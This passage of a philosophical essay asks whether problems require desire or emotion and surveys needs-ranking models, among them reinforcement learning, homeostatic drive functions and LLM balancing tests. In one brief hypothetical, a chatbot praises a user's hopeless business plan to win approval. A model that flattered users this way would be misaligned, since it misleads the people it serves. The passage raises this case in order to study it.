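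A Humean can reply that she already had a standing desire to avoid future pain but no occasion to notice it. This is hard to test, because both sides expect a prudent person to book the appointment. Philip Pettit, replying to Smith in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), objects that Smith neither identifies nor settles the central issue between the two sides. Showing that a desire is always present would leave Nagel's question open, since a belief might have produced the desire.

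John McDowell defends a similar view about virtue. A kind person may be moved just by seeing that a friend is upset and needs company. The party she is missing no longer counts as a reason at all, so she doesn't weigh it against her friend's need. Sinhababu (2016) explains in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* that McDowell attributes this to a perceptual capacity that does not include desire. T. M. Scanlon (1998) argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* that judging that one has a reason to do something can itself move a rational person. He thinks much of what people call desire consists in having their attention drawn insistently to apparent reasons. Michael Huemer, in *Moral Motivation*, likewise holds that reason sometimes produces moral judgments that motivate action independently of desire.

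Humeans often answer with cases of depression. A depressed man may believe that he has good reason to phone his friend but feel no inclination to. Humeans argue that if the belief were enough to motivate him, he would phone. But a desire can also fail to produce action, for instance when someone is asleep, and nobody concludes from this that desires don't motivate. Scanlon could say that depression stops the judgment from having its normal effect. So the case shows that someone can believe he has a reason to act without being motivated to, but it doesn't settle whether a healthy person needs a desire as well as the belief.

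Neil Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) is one of the fullest recent defences of Hume. It defends a strong version of the theory, on which desire is necessary for action and reasoning can't produce a new desire unless it starts from an existing one. The second claim answers Nagel directly, because it rules out a desire that comes from belief alone.

In *Humean Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), Sinhababu tries to explain the cases that Stephen Darwall, Scanlon and John Searle had offered against the Humean theory. In Darwall's case, a student called Roberta, who grew up in comfort, sees a film about the hardship of textile workers. She decides to help with a boycott, apparently without any earlier desire that the boycott would serve. Sinhababu argues that Roberta probably already wanted people not to suffer, and that the film strengthened this desire by making the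 suffering vivid. The desire would also explain why the film upsets her, why she keeps thinking about the workers, and why she is pleased when the boycott does well, whereas a belief that she ought to help would not by itself predict all of this.

This is a good argument about Roberta, but it makes feeling part of the evidence for desire. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) presents the Humean view as the best explanation of how human beings act, think and feel. This kind of argument can't establish that a machine needs desires, because a machine may not show the pattern of feeling and attention that desires are meant to explain. Smith's argument is about acting for a reason as such, so it could apply to a machine, but the desires it supports need not involve feeling.

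### Desires that nobody feels

Hume recognised that people can be motivated without strong feeling. He describes *calm passions*, which "produce little emotion in the mind" and which people know mostly by their effects. They include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general inclination towards good and away from evil. Because acting on a calm passion feels much like reasoning, people mistake one for the other. When someone resists a temptation for the sake of a distant goal, people say that reason has overcome passion, but Hume thinks a calm passion has overcome a violent one. He calls the habit of acting on calm passions over violent ones *strength of mind*.

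Hume writes "little emotion", not "none", and elsewhere classes passions as impressions, which suggests that he thought they were all felt at least faintly. Smith argues that a person can have a desire without ever feeling it as one. In his example, John walks out of his way each morning to buy his newspaper from a stand with mirrors behind the counter, although he could get the same paper on his direct route. John would angrily deny that he goes there to look at himself, but if he stops going when the mirrors are removed, the best explanation may be that he wanted to. Smith concludes that a state is a desire because of what it disposes a person to do, not because of how it feels.

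Mark Platts had put the difficulty as a dilemma. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* devotes a chapter to it and to the contrast between "phenomenological" and "ordinary" conceptions of desire. If desires have to be felt, it seems false that every action involves one, since people do many things out of duty or routine without feeling any desire to. If desires don't have to be felt, the claim that every action involves one may mean little more than that people who act have goals. Smith accepts that desires don't have to be felt, but denies that this makes the claim trivial. Marsh can't accept this option, because her conclusion that unfeeling machines cannot decide depends on the premise that wanting is emotional.

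The thin sense has its own difficulty, which Warren Quinn illustrates in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993) with a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he takes no pleasure in turning radios on. He has a thin desire, but it is odd to say that a silent radio is a problem for him, even if the switch is stuck. He might lack a feeling, in which case a problem would require a rich desire after all. But he might equally lack a reason. If he thought the radios carried flood warnings, a silent one with a stuck switch would clearly be a problem, however calm he was about it.

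### The Weather Watchers

Quinn's man is disposed to act without caring. Galen Strawson describes creatures in the opposite condition in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground on another planet, have sensations, thoughts and emotions. They take a deep interest in the local weather, hoping for some kinds and dreading others. But they can't move, and Strawson stipulates that they aren't even disposed to behave in any way.

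If a Weather Watcher, which has no disposition to act, hopes all morning for the sun to come out, it seems natural to say that it wants sun. In that case, desire can't consist in a disposition to act. Strawson prefers a pleasure-based theory of desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he also argues that a state can be about something only if it is connected to consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely tied to desire.

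Defenders of the dispositional theory can say that the Watchers would move into the sun if they had legs. That is true of a paralysed person, whose injury blocks an existing disposition. But the Watchers never had such a disposition, and legs wouldn't give them one, since nothing in them connects hoping for sun with moving towards it. A better reply is that the Watchers have wishes rather than desires. People can wish that they had never been born, or that pi were a rational number, and no action would help with either. It is also hard to imagine the Watchers without any dispositions. If one of them dreads hail, it presumably keeps thinking about hail, and perhaps tries to think of something else. Directing attention is arguably a kind of action, though it doesn't affect the weather.

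Whether to call the Watchers' hopes "desires" is partly a choice about words, and it matters less to the common argument than whether a Watcher can have a problem. Suppose one of them faces a year of hail. It has no thin desire for the hail to stop, because nothing in it is disposed to stop the hail. It has no rich desire either, since a rich desire is a thin desire with feeling added. Yet things are going badly by a standard that it feels keenly. If the definition of "problem" excludes this case because a Watcher isn't an agent, that looks like a reason to widen the definition. If so, a problem doesn't strictly require even a thin desire, although the standard here comes from feeling, which gives some support to those who connect problems with emotion.

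### A thermostat, a heating controller and a chatbot

Most machines are more like the man with the radios than the Weather Watchers. They do things, but there is little sign that they mind how things turn out. Whether they have desires depends on which theory of desire is right. Examples of such machines are a thermostat set to 20 °C, a heating controller that learns from reward, and a chatbot whose user has asked it to keep the house comfortable and given it access to the boiler.

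| What it takes to desire something | Thermostat | Learning controller | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to bring it about | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the task lasts |
| A disposition to do whatever one believes will bring it about | No | Perhaps, if it has a model of the house | Disputed |
| A disposition to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it doesn't | No sign of it | No sign of it | Disputed |
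| Using representations of it to drive reward-based learning | No | Probably | Perhaps in training, but not afterwards |
| Behaviour that is well explained by the desire | Barely | Yes | Often |

The simplest dispositional theory counts too many dispositions as desires. It implies, for example, that a person who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Philosophers therefore usually add beliefs, so that someone who wants a mango is disposed to do whatever she thinks will get her one, such as looking in the fridge, going to the shop or asking a friend. The thermostat fails this test because it keeps sending the same signal when the boiler breaks, whereas Ana can light a fire, put on a coat or phone a plumber.

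Daniel Dennett didn't draw a sharp line between systems that have desires and systems that don't. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does, a strategy he called the *intentional stance*. This strategy can predict what a thermostat does, but explaining how the thermostat works is just as easy. In *True Believers* (1981), he pointed out that the same simple device could regulate something different if attached to other equipment, so very little about it ties its states to the warmth of a room. If the device had more sensors and more ways of heating the house, interpreting it as having beliefs and desires about warmth would become more specific and more useful.

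Fred Dretske used learning to distinguish behaviour governed by thought from behaviour that is not. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck at them when its visual system enters a state that correlates with red pellets. Dretske thinks that the state then causes pecking because of what it indicates, and that thought therefore governs the bird's behaviour. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and causes heating, but a designer made that connection and the thermostat learned nothing. Dennett questioned why learning should matter when evolution or a designer can produce the same arrangement.

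Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to label pictures of pandas by adjusting itself whenever its answer differed from the correct one. It satisfies Dretske's conditions but doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin attributes this to a lack of *instrumental* behaviour, meaning behaviour that a system produces because it leads to good results later. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so planning ahead would not improve its results.

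A reinforcement-learning system does affect what comes next. It receives a number, the reward, after each action, and learns to choose actions that increase its total reward over time. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, the system adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

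Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the heating controller can preheat a cold house at six in the morning, which loses it 1 point for fuel, and receives 10 points for keeping the house warm at seven. γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each error moves its estimate by half the error. On the first morning, preheating brings only the loss of 1 point, so its estimate falls to −0.5. An hour later the 10 points arrive, and the estimate for keeping a warm house warm rises to 5. If the controller tries preheating again the next day, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − (−0.5) = 4, so the estimate for preheating rises to 1.5. The estimate for doing nothing in a cold house is still 0, so the controller now starts the boiler at six, despite the immediate loss, because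 of the reward that follows at seven.

Butlin argues that a system is an agent with goals if it has learned to select its outputs for their contribution to later success. He warns that having a goal in this sense differs from having a goal in mind, as a person might. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do what may reasonably be called acting for reasons. That would bring such a controller close to what Smith requires.

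Butlin's emphasis on history has the odd result that a second controller, trained only to copy the first one's choices, would not be an agent, even though it would heat the same house at the same hour. He would also exclude a planner that uses a model its programmer wrote, however good its plans. History may well matter to whether a goal is the machine's own, but it matters less to whether the machine can find a problem, since both controllers would respond to a cold house in the same way.

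On Schroeder's reward-based theory, to desire a warm house is to use representations of a warm house to drive reward-based learning. The learning controller is a natural candidate for having this desire, provided that it represents the warmth and doesn't merely receive a number. Schroeder's theory separates desire from pleasure, and there is some evidence that the brain does too. Rats without a working dopamine reward system still seem to enjoy sweet tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting on that system. But his theory also implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might have desires, if it could represent things and learn in the right way. Reward might be what a system wants, or it might instead shape what the system wants. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* favours something like the second view, comparing a model-based learner to an agent with desires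 plus a little demon that manipulates them.

In *Frustration due to failed plan*, the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen contrasts "cold" desire, which amounts to having a goal, with "hot" desire, which people find hard to resist. He then defines desire as a process that suggests a state as a goal because it looks rewarding and fairly easy to reach. This definition doesn't exactly fit either the thin or the rich sense. When chocolate comes into view, the process suggests having the chocolate as a goal, and the planning system may accept or reject the suggestion. Hyvärinen accepts that a thermostat has a goal, but it has no desires by his definition, because nothing in it suggests goals.

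Chatbots are the hardest of these cases. In 2022, Butlin argued that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs in training don't affect its later inputs. He noted that developers sometimes fine-tune such models with reinforcement learning, and that a chatbot able to predict and evaluate the course of a conversation could act instrumentally. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, in which opening one file affects what the model reads next. By Butlin's test, this considerably strengthens the case for agency. Schroeder's theory counts against it once training ends, because a chatbot with fixed weights no longer learns from reward in that sense.

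Another approach, *interpretationism*, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, and stress that it allows very simple creatures to have such states and doesn't require consciousness. They are interested in it because language models sometimes seem to refer to new things, which is easy to explain if the models have intentions but hard to explain if they only pass on meanings from human text, as a library does.

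In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take up the further question of what a chatbot would want. A polite answer could come from a desire to help the user, to win approval or to stay in character as an assistant. Telling these desires apart requires a case where they lead to different behaviour. If a user proudly presents a hopeless business plan, a chatbot that wanted approval would praise it, and one that wanted to help would point out the flaws. If a chatbot praised or criticised the plan depending on how the user phrased the question, neither desire would explain its behaviour well.

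Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind*, examine both the inner workings and the behaviour of language models. They argue that the models have internal representations but find the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, thinks that even on a generous reading the models have few mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the models have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. None of these disagreements depends on whether chatbots feel anything, so a sceptic about machine emotion can't assume she has settled them. Researchers have also begun to measure how consistent the models' preferences are.

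### Premises 1 and 2

Premise 1, that a problem needs a desired state, is true if "desired" only means that the state meets some standard. If "desired" is taken literally, the premise is too strong. A baby with too little vitamin D has a problem by the standard of what its body needs to work properly, but the baby doesn't want vitamin D and isn't disposed to get any. Its parents may want it to have some, but an orphan with the same deficiency would have the same problem.

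The Humean theory doesn't rule out such cases, because it is a theory about what makes agents act. It might explain why a doctor treats the baby, but something was wrong with the baby before the doctor arrived. Getting from the Humean theory to premise 2 requires the further claim that nothing can be better or worse for anyone except in relation to a desire. Neither Hume's nor Smith's argument about motivation establishes that claim.

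Premise 2 is more plausible if it concerns only agents that act on the problems they find. If Smith is right, such agents need thin desires, and if McDowell or Scanlon is right, some of them need only judgments about reasons. The learning controller is a good candidate for having thin desires, so anyone who defends premise 2 in the thin sense has to argue for premise 4. Defending premise 2 in the rich sense requires showing that an agent can't act on a problem without feeling, and the best arguments for that, including Sinhababu's, are about human beings.

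## How competing needs are ranked

A sheep can be thirsty, hungry and too hot at once. If the stream is at the bottom of a hill, the best grass is at the top and the only shade is halfway up, something has to determine where the sheep goes first. According to premise 3 of the common argument, only emotion can do this.

A ranking procedure picks which of an agent's current needs or problems to act on. To do this well, it has to compare needs measured in different units, such as litres of water and degrees of heat. It should also account for how large each deficit is, how soon it will do harm, and whether the agent can do anything about it. The ranking also has to be reasonably stable. If a sheep left a stream as soon as one mouthful made it slightly more hungry than thirsty, it would spend much of its time walking between water and grass.

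### Fixed orders and weighted sums

The simplest way to rank needs is in a fixed order, like the circuit that lets an alarm's smoke signal override its low-battery chirp. A sheep with a fixed order might always deal with thirst before heat and heat before hunger. It would only have to register which needs it had, not how large they were. But if it was starving and slightly thirsty, it would leave good grass to find water.

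The psychologist Abraham Maslow put human needs in a well-known order, starting with physiological needs such as food and water and ending with self-actualisation. Morignot and Hayes-Roth (1995), in *Why does an Agent Act*, adapted his order for a mobile robot that ran errands in an office. The robot's physiological need was battery charge, and its safety need was to avoid stairs and hostile agents. It also had motivations to carry out other agents' requests, finish its own jobs and explore new areas. Instead of following a fixed order, the robot gave each option a score:

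score = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ × rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a motivation, sᵢ is its current strength, and rᵢ is how relevant the option is to it. The sum runs over all five motivations.

Suppose battery charge has a weight of 5 and other agents' requests have a weight of 3. While the battery is nearly full, the motivation to recharge has a strength of only 0.1, so recharging scores 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. If someone has asked for a book and the motivation to meet that request has a strength of 0.6, fetching the book scores 3 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so the robot fetches it. When the battery runs low and the motivation to recharge reaches 0.8, recharging scores 5 × 0.8 × 1 = 4 and takes priority.

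Morignot and Hayes-Roth turn Maslow's order of needs into a set of decreasing weights, but a motivation with a low weight can still take priority if it is strong enough. Different weights produce different characters. Morignot and Hayes-Roth compare an agent that weights learning above its physical needs to a starving artist.

In an early trial, the robot was delivering a book and some photocopies when its need for charge passed a threshold. It generated a goal of recharging, went to the nearest socket, and then finished the delivery. Nothing in this process resembles an emotion, unless the rising measure of need counts as one. But Morignot and Hayes-Roth had not yet measured how well the robot performed, and they warned that weights which suit one environment may not suit another.

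### Deadlines and the chance of success

A weighted sum doesn't account for time unless the designer builds it into the strengths. Some computer operating systems use a rule called *earliest deadline first*, under which the computer always works on whichever task is due soonest. Liu and Layland (1973), in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, studied repeating jobs on a single processor that can switch between them at any moment. They proved that if any schedule can meet every deadline, this rule will too.

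The earliest-deadline-first rule can go badly wrong when there is too much to do. Suppose it is five o'clock and a man has two errands. Returning a library book takes 40 minutes, and it is due by six. Collecting his heart medicine takes an hour, and the pharmacy closes at half past six. If he follows the rule, he goes to the library first and reaches the pharmacy ten minutes after it closes. The rule compares only deadlines, so it can't take into account that the medicine matters more than a library fine.

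The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner combined size, time and the chance of success in his Psi theory, a computer model of how people and animals choose what to do. Dörner and Güss (2013) describe it in *PSI*. Each need has a strength, which depends on how large the deficit is, and an urgency, which rises as time runs out. The program also estimates how likely it is to satisfy the need. In a simple version of the rule,

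priority = (strength + urgency) × expected success

Suppose the sheep's thirst has a strength of 0.7, but the stream has often been dry lately, so the expected success of going to drink is 0.3. Its hunger has a strength of 0.4, and grass is all around, so the expected success of grazing is 0.9. If neither need is urgent, thirst gets a priority of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and hunger gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the sheep grazes. If dehydration is close enough to add 0.6 for urgency, thirst rises to (0.7 + 0.6) × 0.3 = 0.39, and the sheep sets off for the stream.

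Multiplying by expected success stops an agent from wasting time on needs it is unlikely to meet, but it makes the ranking depend heavily on the agent's estimate of its chances. If the sheep put its chance of finding water at 0.1, thirst would get a priority of only 0.13, and the sheep would keep grazing while it died of thirst.

Psi also deals with the problem of an agent switching back and forth between needs. The need that currently controls behaviour gets a bonus, so another need has to exceed it by a margin to take over. Dörner thinks that emotions consist partly of changes to settings like this margin. His theory therefore gives emotion a role in adjusting the ranking, but a program can calculate the priorities without emotion.

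### The drive function

These rules rank needs, but they don't explain how an animal learns which actions will satisfy them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tried to explain both. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood glucose. An animal's drive, D, measures how far that point is from the set points:

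D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h*ᵢ is the set point of a variable, hᵢ is its current level, and n and m are fixed numbers that control how deficits turn into drive. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers D:

r = D(before) − D(after)

On this definition, food rewards a hungry animal because it brings the animal closer to its set point, but too much food is punishing because it takes the animal past that point. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, much like the one in the heating controller, then learns which actions bring the most reward.

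If n is 2 and m is 1, D is the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose an animal has a water deficit of 8 and a food deficit of 2, so D = 64 + 4 = 68. A drink that cuts the water deficit by 2 lowers D to 36 + 4 = 40, a reward of 28. A meal that cuts the food deficit by 2 lowers D to 64, a reward of 4. The animal therefore drinks first, and nothing in the calculation refers to a feeling. After three drinks, both deficits are 2 and the two rewards are equal. If water always came first, the animal would keep drinking until its water deficit was zero.

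The squaring produces this ranking. If n and m are both 1, D is the total deficit, and the drink and the meal each bring a reward of 2, so the rule ranks the larger and smaller needs equally.

Keramati and Gutkin show that if n > m > 1, the drive function matches four facts about animal behaviour:

- A larger amount of food or water is more rewarding than a smaller one.
- Food is more rewarding the hungrier the animal is.
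- A strong need makes it less rewarding to satisfy an unrelated need.
- Animals tend to avoid risk.

The sum of squares doesn't account for the third fact, because m is 1. Cutting thirst from 2 to 1 brings a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, however hungry the animal is. If n is 4 and m is 2, the same drink brings a reward of 3 when the animal isn't hungry, but only about 0.46 when its food deficit is 4. This drop in reward fits evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

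Changing m doesn't affect which of two certain and immediate outcomes ranks higher, because taking a root never changes which of two numbers is larger. But m does matter when the comparison includes something outside D, such as effort. For example, an animal might walk a long way for a drink worth 3 but not for one worth 0.46.

Maximising reward could in principle conflict with staying healthy. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it doesn't, provided the animal discounts future rewards. For any route that ends at the set point,

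total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor. Since D₀ is fixed, the route with the most reward is also the route with the least drive along the way. Suppose D starts at 10 and an animal can take it through 2 to 0, or through 30 to 0. If γ is 1, both routes earn a total of 10, because the animal gets back every loss later. If γ is 0.9, the first route earns 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8 and the second earns −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7. The animal then has a reason to avoid the dangerous route.

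### What the simulations reproduced

In one simulation, Keramati and Gutkin modelled an animal that acts before a deficit appears. In an earlier experiment, rats received a cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the injections lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents that could either start a warming response or do nothing also learned to start it, because it kept them closer to their set point over the day. A simple thermostat could not do this because it responds only after the temperature has moved away from the set point.

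Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an experiment on thirst. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouths of some birds and straight into the stomachs of others. Birds in the first group quickly switched to the yellow key and stopped once they had drunk enough. Birds in the second group never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. To reproduce this result, Keramati and Gutkin assumed that animals calculate reward from what the mouth senses, whereas the state of the body depends on what it actually receives. The model therefore ranks outcomes by how much they seem likely to lower D, and this estimate can be wrong. For example, an animal may work for saccharin, which tastes like sugar but contains no energy.

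When two compartments offered the same average amount of food, simulated agents learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply, because rare large deficits were worse for them than frequent small ones. Agents also learned to avoid dangerous extremes without visiting them. One that started 30 units from its set point, and moved one unit at a time, never went beyond 40 in a million steps. Early on it moved at random, so it was unlikely to go far in one direction before turning back. It then learned from each step back that moving outwards was worse.

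In a simulation of overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of need. Agents that could eat such food settled above their set point, so something like pleasure made the ranking worse for the body. But Keramati and Gutkin put the bonus in by hand, and in ordinary conditions taste may be a good guide to what food contains.

These results show that a fairly simple rule can produce many of the patterns people explain by saying an animal wants something, but not that brains use the rule. The model has several free parameters, and the simulations mostly reproduce the shape of the data. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt hunger, but notes that the relevant brain activity could represent the internal state rather than the drive. Keramati and Gutkin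 say that the theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, so it doesn't explain why an animal seeks company or novelty.

### Whether needs can be added up

Suppose an animal is trapped in a burning building. Its heat deficit is 6 and its oxygen deficit is 5, and it will die if heat reaches 10 or oxygen reaches 6. It can cut either deficit by 2 with one action. If D is the sum of the squared deficits, cooling down lowers D by 36 − 16 = 20, and getting air lowers it by 25 − 9 = 16. The animal therefore deals with the heat first, although it is one unit from suffocating and four from overheating.

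The mistake comes from treating a unit of heat as equivalent to a unit of oxygen. Dividing each deficit by its lethal limit changes the ranking:

| | Heat | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 6 | 5 |
| Lethal limit | 10 | 6 |
| Fall in D from a cut of 2, raw deficits | 20 | 16 |
| Deficit divided by limit | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Fall in D from the same cut, divided deficits | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Oxygen now ranks first. Neither calculation involves a feeling, so the improvement comes entirely from better information about what each deficit does to the body.

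Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, use the example of a burning building to argue that needs can't be added into a single total. They say that 8/10 of overheating is not the same as 8/10 of suffocation. If it were, an animal with both would have a "total need" of 16/20, and could reduce the total by avoiding the flames without getting air, and so suffocate. They conclude that needs differ in kind, as weight and height do, and that an organism has to treat each as its own category.

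The example is a problem for an animal that stops as soon as its total need has fallen a bit, but less of a problem for one that keeps choosing whatever lowers D most. If both deficits are 8, cutting the heat deficit to 6 lowers the sum of squares by 28. Cutting it by another 2 would lower the sum by only 20, while cutting the oxygen deficit by 2 would lower it by 28, so the animal seeks air next.

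The comparison with weight and height isn't decisive either. Doctors combine a person's age and blood pressure in a single estimate of her risk of a heart attack, although it would make no sense to add the two numbers together. They can do this because both affect the same outcome, and so do needs, since heat and lack of oxygen can both kill.

In a footnote, Solms and colleagues make a better argument, that a simple sum obscures hard limits. Suppose the animal's heat deficit is 9 and its oxygen deficit is 5, and it could escape the flames through a room full of smoke. That route would cut the heat deficit to 2 but raise the oxygen deficit to 6.5. Even with each deficit divided by its limit, the sum of squares would fall from about 1.50 to 1.21, so under the rule the animal should enter the smoky room. But it would die there, because 6.5 exceeds the oxygen limit and cooling down can't compensate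 for suffocation.

A designer can fix this and still use a sum by letting each need contribute −ln(1 − x), where x is the deficit divided by its limit. This contribution grows without bound as x approaches 1, so no amount of cooling can outweigh a lethal lack of oxygen. The designer can instead reject any action that would take a variable past its limit, and use the sum to choose among the rest. Machines can have such needs too. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) represents energy, heat and mechanical strain as bounded variables and adds a penalty for leaving their preferred ranges.

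Dividing by the limits also ignores how fast each variable is changing. An animal at 0.6 of its limit for heat may have an hour to live, while one at 0.5 of its limit for oxygen has two minutes. To rank these needs properly, the agent still has to work out deadlines, by predicting when each variable will reach its limit and how long the remedy will take.

In the same footnote, Solms and colleagues grant that an organism or artificial agent must finally use one criterion to choose between courses of action. Their criterion is *expected free energy*, which roughly measures how far a course of action is likely to leave the agent from its preferred states and how uncertain the agent would remain. They stress that the agent calculates it from a model that keeps its needs separate, but the drive function also keeps each deficit separate until the final step. Keramati and Gutkin also propose that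 drive is equivalent to *surprise*, the basis of the free-energy approach, which measures how improbable a state is for an organism of that kind.

The two sides therefore disagree less than the slogan about 8/10 suggests. Adding raw deficits is a bad way to rank needs, and any sum that lets comfort make up for death is worse. But an agent can still reduce its needs to one number, as Solms and colleagues' own agent does.

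Solms and colleagues' agent has three needs in a simulated world. It prioritises one by comparing it with the others and with the opportunities it detects or expects, and handles the rest with fixed routines, so priority depends on context. Their example is a lecturer who notices a full bladder only when the lecture ends, unless the need becomes acute. The Psi rule can produce a similar result, because the expected success of relieving the bladder is low while the lecturer faces an audience. Solms and colleagues also hold that the prioritised need must be felt, but an argument about addition is not enough to show this.

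### A separate module for each need

An agent can also keep its needs separate while it learns. Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds*, gave each need its own learning module. In their simulations, an agent moves around a grid and must find several resources to keep its internal variables near their set points. A conventional agent learns from a single reward that combines all its needs, whereas each module in the modular agent learns only from changes in its own variable. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes how this leads the modules to follow different policies.

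The modules still have to share one body. Each module scores every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. If the water module gives left 5 and right 1, and the food module gives left 2 and right 5, the agent goes left, because left totals 7 and right totals 6. So even this agent reduces its needs to one number per action, but later than an agent with a combined reward does.

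The modular agents did better. According to an earlier report of the work, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), they explored well without anything added to make them explore, reached their set points faster, and stayed closer to them after conditions changed. A likely reason for the exploration is that an unmet need keeps growing until its module outweighs the others and the agent goes somewhere new. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes the main benefit of modularity as greater efficiency in complex environments.

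This gives some support to Solms and colleagues' advice to keep needs distinct, but only as design advice. The conventional agents could also rank their needs, but less efficiently. As far as anyone can tell, the modular agents had no more feeling than the conventional ones.

Separate modules can also make ranking worse. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that an agent can choose badly if each module scores actions as if it will control all later ones. For example, a robot might have water one step to the left and food one step to the right, where taking either means losing the other. Each is worth 10 points, and the discount factor is 0.9. The water module scores going left at 10, going right at 0 and waiting at 9, because its scores are calculated as if the robot will go left on the next step. The food module also scores waiting at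 9, as if the robot will go right on the next step. Waiting gets a total of 18 and either direction gets 10, so the robot never moves. Russell and Zimdars's solution is for each module to learn from the actions the whole agent actually takes.

### Language models with two variables to balance

A language model asked to manage a budget or a building is given no drive function, so it has to work out the ranking of needs from a description. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could do this over many steps. In the simplest test, the model had to keep one variable close to a target. At each step it read the current level and its recent rewards, then replied with an amount to consume. Random changes then pushed the level up or down. The model earned a point for each unit it consumed, but lost 10 points for each unit of deviation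 whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps.

Both models mostly succeeded with one variable. With two, they often did well for tens of steps and then drove one variable far above its target. In one of GPT-4o mini's runs, the second variable was 24 units too high at step 10 and 10,978 units too high at step 100, while the first stayed close to its target. At step 99, the model consumed 325 units of the second resource, gaining 325 points and losing nearly 110,000.

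This wasn't strictly a failure to rank needs, because the two variables were independent and the model could adjust both at every step. Another test did require a trade-off. The model had 10 units to divide between two goals at each step, and each extra unit was worth less the more that goal already had. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the end, another unit would have been worth about seven times as much if given to the second goal. Telling the models to balance the goals helped, but in one run with that hint GPT-4o mini still gave everything to a single goal from the sixth step.

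Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may teach models to add up rewards linearly. This would fit the test with a shared budget, because a plain sum gives an agent no reason to prefer balance. But it doesn't fit the runaway consumption, since even a plain sum of the points would have favoured stopping. Their suggestion that models start copying their own recent answers fits that case better. For long stretches of the worst run, GPT-4o mini's consumption rose by exactly five units each time it consumed the second resource.

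*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same work, reports that models which switched to a single objective usually did not recover. The set-up partly explains this, because a model could not consume a negative amount and had to wait for random changes to bring a high level down. But waiting was the right response, and the models had managed it when there was only one variable.

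Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of failures but no overall scores, so it isn't clear how common each kind was. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones handle long tasks much better. Even if newer models failed in the same way, that would be poor evidence that balancing needs requires emotion. A program of a few lines, with no feelings, could avoid the runaway consumption by measuring how far each variable was below its target and consuming only that amount.

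## How an urgent problem interrupts other work

An agent can use a ranking formula to decide what to do next, but only if it stops to apply the formula. Suppose a hotel manager has 30 things to watch and needs ten seconds to assess each one. A full review takes her five minutes. If she starts one every ten minutes, she spends half her day on reviews, and a fire in the kitchen could still burn for nearly ten minutes before she checks there. With fewer reviews, she would get more work done but find the fire later. An agent with limited attention therefore needs something quicker than a full ranking to make it stop and look.

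### Simon's interrupt system

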